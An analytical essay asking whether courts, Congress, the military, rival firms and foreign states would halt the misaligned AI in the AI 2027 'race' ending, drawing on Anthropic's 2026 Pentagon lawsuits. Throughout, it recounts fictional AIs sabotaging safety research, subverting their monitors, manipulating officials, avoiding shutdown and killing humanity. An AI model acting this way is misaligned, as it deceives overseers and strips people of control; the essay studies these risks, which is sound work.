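# Would real institutions stop the AI 2027 race ending before its catastrophe?

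## What happens in the race ending and when control is lost

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a dated story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to October 2027, by which time its newest AI is better than any human at AI research. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect of working against them, and in mid-2030 a successor of that AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the suspect AI down and people stay in control. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier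 style.

In the race ending, about two and a half years pass between the winter when the AI wins the US government's trust and the killing. Governments, courts, armies and competing companies still exist during that time, and critics often find it strange that none of them steps in. Judging this objection requires knowing what these institutions do in the story and when stopping the AI becomes impossible.

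### How much the authors claim

AI 2027's authors call their scenario "one of many possible futures" and compare writing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario's web page because readers had taken the title as a firm date. They had considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

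AI 2027 also becomes less confident as the story goes on. It describes the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest. From October 2027, the story depends on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which the paper compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

In August 2026, Lifland said on episode *50* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the authors tried to write down what they thought most likely on the large questions, including government involvement and misalignment (an AI pursuing goals other than those its developers meant it to have). They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they chose for the AI. The biological weapon that ends the story is also such a detail, since Lifland thinks the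 outcome is overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything. An objection to the weapon therefore weakens the scenario only a little, while an objection to the government's conduct is more serious because the authors meant to get that right.

The AI 2027 authors have moved their dates both later and earlier since publication. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately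 slows development by much. The scenario's dates are thus close to its authors' expectations again, but the forecast does not address whether anyone would intervene.

### The race ending, from the leak to the killing

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human, running as 300,000 copies. It is misaligned and has begun to sabotage research that might expose it. An older model, Agent-3, finds evidence of this, all of it circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety tasks, as would be expected if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover where its work does not call for them. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, which built on a model that China stole from OpenBrain in February, is only two months behind.

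In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and US officials, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. In the slowdown ending, two members change sides and the committee votes 6–4 against continuing, which decides humanity's fate in the story.

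In November Agent-4 produces a successor, Agent-5, and designs it to serve Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. OpenBrain puts 400,000 copies to work inside the company. The Oversight Committee is delighted with the results and grants Agent-5 more autonomy. During December the system spreads through the government. Leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military commanders can talk to it directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours every day.

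By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. People still have to approve its high-level decisions, and they almost always do. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about America. Both countries then set up special economic zones, where an AI plans the factories and ordinary regulation does not apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

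A treaty ends the arms race in 2029. Each country agrees to replace its AI with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to help both nations flourish but embodies a bargain between two misaligned systems. The zones spread around the world, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled them along with large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. About three months later, in mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

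Lifland told AXRP that the AIs in the scenario are "not in a rush" to act against people and first want to be nearly certain that they could survive without them. The authors attribute the long wait, which critics find implausible, to this caution.

### Two points of no return

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) ends its chapter on December 2027 by saying that, in retrospect, this was "probably the last month" in which people had "any plausible chance" of deciding what became of them. A little earlier in the same chapter, Agent-5 considers an open coup and decides against it because people could still likely "pull the plug" if they tried. A note explains that people still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, and with these they might stop Agent-5 permanently or set it back for a long time.

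The two statements are compatible if December 2027 is both the last month in which a shutdown would work and the last in which anyone might order one, but that reading fits poorly with what follows. In January 2028 humans still have their lead in soldiers and nuclear weapons, and Agent-5 still has no robot industry to sustain it. The willingness to act, however, has mostly gone. In its own short summary of the race ending, the AI Futures Project describes the government as so influenced by the AI that it is "very unlikely to shut it down". In the same summary, everything appears to go well until the AIs have enough hard power to overcome humanity, which happens later.

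We therefore need to separate two dates. The *political point of no return* is the date after which no one able to order a shutdown will do so. The *physical point of no return* is the date after which a shutdown order would fail.

In the race ending, the political point falls at about the end of 2027. AI 2027 gives no date for the physical point, but it must come after December 2027, when pulling the plug would still probably work, and no later than the end of 2029, by which time everyone in the story knows that the AIs would win a fight. The date within that range depends on the kind of shutdown. An instruction sent through OpenBrain's own systems might be useless by mid-2028, when Agent-5 has completely subverted the software that monitors it. Cutting the power to the datacenters, or bombing them, might work for some time after that, perhaps until the new weapons and factories are in place.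 The gap between the political and physical points could therefore be anywhere from a few months to most of two years.

Some critics would dispute the October vote itself, but most of the objections concern this gap. Even if no one could defeat Consensus-1 in 2030, a critic only has to believe that at some time in 2028 or early 2029, a president, a general or a foreign government would still have a working means of stopping Agent-5 and find a reason to use it. Such a reversal, in which people with power later decide to halt, withdraw or shut down an AI they had allowed, would save humanity in the story despite the committee's mistake. AI 2027 has to show that no reversal would happen, and it cannot rely on the AI's superior weapons to explain why, because the AI does not yet have them during this period.

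Kokotajlo had been thinking along these lines well before the scenario. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date to plan around is the day on which people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". This could happen years before any AI visibly holds power. He gave three examples:

- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and other developers will soon release their own.
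- Weak, narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- Persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments and AI projects cannot take the risk seriously.

The race ending has something of all three, although the systems that spread through its economy are far from weak. Kokotajlo's 2020 definition places the point of no return when the people worried about AI lose their influence. That arguably happens with the October vote, after which the worried members of OpenBrain's safety team can only hope that they were wrong. The political point of no return depends on everyone who could order a shutdown, worried or not, so it has not passed in November, when the President can still order one.

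Neither date has to be a sharp cutoff. Kokotajlo acknowledged in the same post that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and the December sentence also contains the hedges "probably" and "plausible". If the loss is gradual, a reversal in the spring of 2028 would be unlikely but possible, and the dispute would be about how unlikely.

### What institutions do in the story

AI 2027 does take institutions into account. In the second half of 2027, many people in the story try to slow OpenBrain down or prepare to do so.

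| Date | Who acts | What they do | Result in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Competing US AI companies | Press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain | They are too late; OpenBrain has the President's support |
| August | US and OpenBrain officials | Agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters with suspicious activity | Nobody uses it |
| August | China | Approaches US diplomats about arms control | The approach leads nowhere |
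| September | OpenBrain's safety team | Asks to suspend Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 | Leadership is interested but fears losing the lead to China |
| October | Congress | Subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers; many legislators want to stop AI | No law or order follows |
| October | European leaders, with India, Israel, Russia and China | Demand a pause | OpenBrain carries on |
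| October | The White House | Sets up the Oversight Committee and considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO | The CEO stays after employees protest; the committee votes to continue |
| November | China's leader | Offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development | The President declines, though most Americans favor talks |

Most of these efforts fail before Agent-5 exists, and their failure doesn't require superhuman persuasion. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, China is close behind, and OpenBrain has an ally in the White House. For example, officials agree in August on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anything suspicious turns up. In September, something suspicious turns up in the country's most important AI system, but AI 2027 never mentions the shutdown system again.

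After December 2027 the attempts stop. A few people continue to warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but the public ignores them. Other countries watch the military buildup of 2028 and 2029 in horror, but AI 2027 describes no attempt by any of them to halt it. The race ending includes no court rulings and does not mention the US presidential election due in November 2028. Some of these omissions may be for brevity, since AI 2027 gives all of 2028 about as much space as a single busy month of 2027. Still, nobody in the story tries a shutdown during these months, when one might work. The critics therefore ask why reactions as strong as those of October 2027 would stop working, or stop occurring, while people still have the means to shut the AI down.

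## The case that courts, Congress, the military and bureaucracy would intervene

Anyone who wanted to stop Agent-5 in 2028 would have to overrule the President or change the President's mind. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo described an army of superintelligent AIs that spends 2028 working with the President and the company to spread through the military and the economy. But courts and Congress do not take orders from the President, and the armed forces and civil service, which do, have their own rules that can slow an order down.

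Critics have published only parts of this case. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has argued that a public backlash will slow AI progress. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that organizations are slow to adopt risky technology. The arguments about courts, congressional powers and military command are reconstructions based on how those institutions work, not on any critic's text.

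### Who could ask a judge to stop an AI

A federal court acts only when someone sues, and that person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A judge would probably dismiss a suit over the risk of extinction, because the Supreme Court requires a threatened injury to be imminent and leaves harms that everyone shares to the elected branches. Individual members of Congress who sue usually lack standing for similar reasons.

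The AI Futures Project's scenario includes people who would have ordinary grounds to sue. In May 2027 OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. They could sue over their jobs and use the suit to obtain company documents. In August the White House draws up a plan to take competing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. It would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defense. If the President carried out the plan, the owners could sue the same day.

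OpenBrain also assures the President in August that its systems are fully obedient. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who could show that the company knowingly lied to get government money could sue on the government's behalf. But such a suit leads to damages, not a shutdown, and the Justice Department can ask the judge to dismiss it.

Better plaintiffs would appear in 2028, because the special economic zones need land, water, power and an exemption from ordinary regulation. Some statutes let the President exempt particular sites on national security grounds, but a waiver as broad as the one in the story would probably need an act of Congress. Without one, neighbors, workers and state governments could sue over pollution or working conditions, and they wouldn't have to persuade a judge that Agent-5 wants to kill anyone. An order that held up construction would leave Agent-5 running,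 but it would delay the robot industry that Agent-5 needs before it can do without people, postponing the physical point of no return.

The usual remedy would be an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. People who disobey risk fines or jail for contempt of court. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction within days or weeks, while the case continues, if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge must also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

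An injunction against a company must rest on a law the company is breaking, and AI 2027 mentions no law against running a misaligned AI. Plaintiffs suing an agency would rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It allows courts to set aside a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", for example because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The agency may then make the same decision with better reasons. The Act also exempts military authority exercised in the field in time of war.

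### Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US government fought in two courts at once over the terms for military use of AI. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration had renamed the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and against mass surveillance of Americans.

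On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that depended on them six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

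The Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, pointed out. Instead, it used two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March. Under the 2018 act, a company has 60 days after receiving notice of its exclusion to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

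| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 provision on military technology purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco (Judge Rita Lin) | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction against the government's measures | 8 April: refusal to suspend the label |
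| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures are unlawful | 25 September: the label is lawful, by 2–1 |
| Appeal | The government appealed the March order on 2 April; both sides agreed to wait for the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the status quo from before the announcements of 27 February. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. Lin delayed the order for seven days so the government could appeal, as Mahima Kapoor reported in *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (2026).

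The lawsuit had already made the government retreat from Hegseth's announcement. According to WileyConnect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department. Under a general license, they could even use it to write software for a military system.

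In August Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also did not fit Section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

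The government also changed its reasons. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped this argument because Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin still rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers, and found for five agencies on one claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

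A week later Michael declared that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Lin had ruled on the label under Section 3252, but the label under the 2018 act remained in force, so the declaration was less defiant than it sounds.

The Washington judges had favored the government from the start. When they refused to suspend the label in April, they weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They also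 suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the label.

The decision of 25 September followed that line. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The outcome depended largely on the wording of the 2018 act, which covers people who "manipulate" a system or "deny" its operation. The majority read "manipulate" as skillful control and "deny" as refusing to allow something, so neither requires bad intent.

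Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a contract term that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the same concern, though CCIA is a trade association of technology companies with an interest in the answer.

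Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

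### What the rulings would mean for Agent-5

In both of Anthropic's cases, the government wanted to stop using an AI and the company objected, so no judge had to decide whether an outsider could force the government to stop. How much the rulings help a critic of AI 2027 therefore depends on who wants the shutdown.

If the President turned against Agent-5 in the spring of 2028, the Washington ruling would allow the Pentagon to exclude OpenBrain at once, without proving that the company or its AI meant harm. Lin's ruling would also leave every agency free to stop using Agent-5 by lawful means.

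A broader order would be more open to legal challenge. If the President told contractors to cut all ties with OpenBrain, or told OpenBrain to switch its AI off, the company could ask for an injunction. Anthropic obtained one in 2026, 27 days after Trump's post. Judges could obstruct a shutdown in the same way that they protected Anthropic from the executive.

Better evidence would help the President in court. Lin objected to a thin record, changing reasons and signs of revenge, and found Claude no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the case against Agent-4 was circumstantial, the warning signs have since disappeared, and Agent-5 would presumably write the company's legal briefs.

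If the President wants to keep Agent-5, the rulings help its opponents much less. Judges who defer to the Pentagon when it drops an AI during a conflict would probably also defer when it adopts one during an arms race. They may also hesitate to cancel a decision that many people depend on. Lin's order cites an earlier case where the federal appeals court for the western states left a flawed agency decision in place because canceling it would have been "economically disastrous" and might have caused blackouts. By late 2028, government lawyers could make the same argument about Agent-5.

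An injunction against OpenBrain might also not reach copies of Agent-5 held by the military. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the Claude models that the Pentagon runs. If the military held Agent-5 on similar terms, the plaintiffs would need another injunction against the Pentagon.

### Congress and voters

Congress has more direct tools than a court. It could pass a law ordering OpenBrain to shut Agent-5 down, although overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Blocking money is easier because spending bills must pass both the House and the Senate. A majority in either could hold up funds for robot factories and new weapons in the fall of 2028, shortly before a presidential election. OpenBrain has private capital, so such a vote would hurt the military buildup more than the company, but the buildup eventually makes the AIs impossible to defeat.

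Whether legislators would use these powers depends partly on voters. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and AI 2027 expects 4% to name AI in 2027, rising to 20% after the October leak. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought AI 2027 underestimated how people would react to AIs that can hack on their own. The AI Futures Project stood by the 4%, replying that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the Gallup figure is hard to move, noting that only 1% had named climate change the month before. Another critic, Max Harms, instead expected the public not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models.

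Dislike of AI is much more common than these percentages suggest. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling center AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The Gallup figures are lower because Gallup counts only people who think of AI before prices, immigration or any other issue, while AP-NORC asks about AI directly. Legislators, however, focus most on issues that decide votes.

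AI 2027 depicts a public that is already hostile to OpenBrain. In July 2027 of the scenario, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove, a net rating of −35%, which is worse than the −24% it cites for OpenAI in April 2025. The scenario assumes that this hostility will not lead to a law. A majority already dislikes the pace of AI development, so critics who expect Congress to act need people to care more about the issue.

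Leicht has proposed that AI progress is homeostatic, meaning that it slows itself down as AI becomes more important. On this view, young companies turn into ordinary corporate suppliers, serving customers uses up chips that would otherwise go to research, and society pushes back. The AI 2027 team agreed that these effects are real, but replied that in their scenario most development happens out of public view, before AI has spread widely.

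Leicht had foreseen this reply, arguing that each new generation of AI costs more and that investors and governments will want to see the previous one succeed in public before they pay for the next. The authors answered that the intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, takes only about a year in their forecast, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. They noted that Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without ever having made a product.

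That answer works better for 2027 than for 2028. Nobody could overlook OpenBrain's public release of a version of Agent-3 in July 2027, the leak of the safety memo in October, or the spread of robot factories during 2028. If Leicht is right about the backlash, it should be strongest in the months when people could still shut the AIs down. AI 2027 instead has the public ignore the few people still giving warnings, and needs a separate argument for why the public would do so.

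The authors accept that public unrest might delay AI. *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, by a writer called Yitzi, describes a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest that push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. In response, the authors supposed that each such shock had a 30% chance of happening. A story built from the most likely events would then leave out every shock, even though at least one would probably happen. With three independent shocks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

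The same arithmetic applies to checks on Agent-5. A lawsuit, a budget fight and a refusal by senior officers might each be improbable, so the scenario could fairly leave each one out, even if at least one would probably occur. This argument is weakest in assuming that the checks are independent. In the race ending, officials in every branch trust and consult the same AI, which could disable all the checks together.

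Congress's record offers critics modest support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so legislators can defy the industry when enough of them object. The Take It Down Act, which became law that May, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Neither measure gave anyone the power to shut down a frontier AI.

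In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on during an American pause and Americans might then end up under Chinese-controlled AI. The same fear motivates OpenBrain's leadership in the story. But Vance did not rule out a pause, and he was answering a hypothetical question, without evidence that an American AI was scheming.

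Kokotajlo evidently thinks governments could choose to delay superintelligence. He and colleagues have since written a policy plan for doing so, which he explained in August 2026 on Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*. But it is easier for politicians to carry out a plan they adopted beforehand than to reverse course once Agent-5 advises them all.

### The armed forces and the civil service

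Even without a political decision to stop, slow procedures might keep Agent-5 away from power for longer than the story allows. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that although companies may invent AI quickly, organizations adopt it only as fast as people and institutions change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It also argues that an AI has to prove reliable in less important decisions before it makes consequential ones, so an AI with bad intentions would have to pass many trials. Agent-5 might pass them all, since it behaves well until it is ready, but the trials would still take time.

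Pentagon vetting can be slow. Anthropic waited through 18 months of it for a clearance to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also conduct security testing and independent evaluation of each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. Testers give the model tasks that resemble real work and compare its behavior with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

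AI 2027 includes some of these delays and checks but leaves out others. In May 2027 everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs to get a security clearance within two months, and most do because officials speed up the process. (Clearing a person differs from clearing a company, so the 18 months are only a rough comparison.) In August the President worries whether it is safe to connect AIs to military command networks, and accepts OpenBrain's assurance that it is. Agent-5 reaches military commanders about a month after its creation, and the story describes no Pentagon evaluation in between. A six-month evaluation would push that back to mid-2028, and might also delay the weapons and factories that depend on the commanders' trust.

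Officers would have their own reasons to go slowly. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Most new autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Under the law of war, commanders can be prosecuted for failing to prevent crimes by their forces that they should have known about. A general who let an AI choose targets would risk ending their career, and perhaps being prosecuted, by relying on a system that nobody in the chain of command understood. Officers must also refuse clearly illegal orders, but an order to use an AI that the Pentagon has approved would rarely be clearly illegal.

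AI 2027 concedes part of this point. In its scenario, the rule that a human must approve important decisions survives into mid-2028 but no longer makes much difference. For the military objection to hold, some officers would have to withhold approval often enough to affect the outcome, even as their own AI adviser warns them about China.

Political leaders can also remove much of the friction. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". The label against Anthropic also came quickly. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that milder measures are not available, and notify Congress. Department rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday and signed the designation the following Tuesday. The government later admitted procedural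 errors, but a court did not rule the label unlawful until late August.

The civil service did not delay the order either, though a judge later found it unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the next day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. Within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The Pentagon needed longer, and in June Michael said it was about two-thirds of the way through its transition, MeriTalk reported. This quick compliance suggests that agencies would help a president who wanted to stop Agent-5, but it gives little reason to think that civil servants would hold Agent-5 back while the President supported it.

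Narayanan and Kapoor accept a further limit on their argument. In a joint statement with several of the AI 2027 authors, which the magazine *Asterisk* published later in 2025, both sides agreed that AI in the near term should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They also agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a few years, but they disagree about whether this will happen.

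The argument from bureaucratic friction is strongest before Agent-5 enters government. Slow clearances and long evaluations in the fall of 2027 would give Congress and the courts more time to act while most officials were still wary. Once the Pentagon has approved Agent-5 and built its plans around it, the same procedures would make it harder to replace, because any new system would have to go through them from the beginning.

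## The case that rival companies and other states would intervene

By 2028 in the race ending, the legislators, officials and generals who might stop Agent-5 consult it every day. But competing AI companies and foreign governments have their own engineers and often their own AIs, and most of them would lose a great deal if OpenBrain won. A few of the governments also have nuclear weapons. Some critics therefore argue that power is too widely divided for one AI to capture everyone who could resist it.

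### Buterin's argument that defenses would spread too

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this case in a July 2025 essay. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay and answered it passage by passage, and other researchers joined the discussion below the post.

Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument. He objects that in the race ending the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power, while other people's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet an infographic in AI 2027 shows cures for cancer and aging, and even mind uploading, by 2029. Buterin thinks a world with such medicine would be very hard to wipe out with a virus.

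The essay estimates how much various defences could slow an airborne disease. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that immediately tell people they are infected, so that they can isolate, might add a factor of 3, and a mild boost to the immune system in the airways a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would die out after such a cut. Sensors that sequence unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it difficult for a biological weapon to spread undetected.

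Buterin agrees that today's governments could not install all this in a few years. But he argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with lamps and filters.

These measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize). Buterin aims only for a high chance that any attack would partly fail, which might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position. The AIs in the race ending should be easy to deter, because they want to be nearly certain of success before they act. But they can also wait, and they would have more robots each year.

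The defense depends on three conditions. The local authorities that run physical security, whether human or AI, must not all answer to Consensus-1. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. It must also not control public information so thoroughly that nobody bothers to prepare. Buterin hopes personal AIs will help people resist such manipulation.

Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. A superhuman bug-finder helps attackers most while only they have it. Once developers have one too, they can remove the bugs before releasing their software, or prove mathematically that the critical parts have none. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin argues that if they couldn't secure the code that keeps people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario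 assumes.

Buterin regards local control of physical security as a political choice that governments have yet to make. They could all come to rely on one contractor, or combine local and open-source systems. He also opposes building a single dominant AI, even a well-meant one, because nobody would have countermeasures if it turned out to be misaligned.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo replied that the race ending contains no trustworthy second-strongest AI. OpenBrain never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and DeepCent's AIs are also misaligned because it has raced just as hard. AI 2027 does not describe what happens to the other American companies, but Kokotajlo imagines that during 2028 the leaders and their AIs "gobble up, partner with, or squash" them. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, applied this to Buterin's filters and sensors, arguing that the best AIs would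 all belong to one coalition and could withhold or botch any defense that threatened their plans.

Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's three conditions might prevent a sudden and total defeat, but not that they would prevent defeat altogether. Even if France's power grid and networks could withstand superintelligent hackers, the country would still have to fight an army of robots and drones produced by the world's two largest economies.

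Lukas Finnveden, who researches AI risk, pointed out that Buterin's first condition is supposed to rule out such an army, because Consensus-1 would not control all the forces even inside the United States. Finnveden doubted that police AIs could hold out against the military's AI. But the government might want several companies to supply its military AI, and then different systems would run different units. This idea gets some support from 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and moved its work to other suppliers.

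Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would survive a betrayal by all of OpenBrain's AIs. He said it would choose not to, because this would slow the race with China, because officials had already decided in late 2027 that the AIs were safe, and because the AIs would lobby against it. Only the last reason depends on superhuman AI.

Kokotajlo also conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's biological strike, and perhaps more like a war, though the AIs would have both more skill and a stronger position. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about assuming that one dominant AI is the only way forward, and would prefer international regulation.

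Kokotajlo then challenged Buterin to write a scenario of a few pages, running to 2035, in which misaligned AIs win the trust of political and corporate leaders but still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools, because nobody would have the technical ability before 2028, and by then Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried. Buterin's argument is weakest on this point. It shows that good defenses are possible by 2030, but the race ending depends on who controls the means of producing them in 2028.

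### Whether a six-month lag is too long

AI 2027 places the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the intelligence explosion. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

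These lags sound short because they are measured in calendar time. In September 2027 of the scenario, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a competitor one month behind would be about four years behind at the ordinary pace of research. Scott Alexander gave this as the reason the scenario has a single leading company, in a passage quoted by the blogger Gatlen in a critique of AI 2027.

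Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organization Forethought, answered that an AI also needs physical infrastructure to take over, and that this takes years to build, so a six-month delay "seems fine". The scenario's figures partly support this. By the end of 2028, the robot economy on its own would double in about a year. A competitor that started six months later from an equal industrial base would have about 71% as many robots as the leader (1/√2), enough to resist. If the doubling time fell to a month, the same delay would leave it with one sixty-fourth as many. AI 2027 treats doubling times of a few weeks as possible eventually, but not in 2028.

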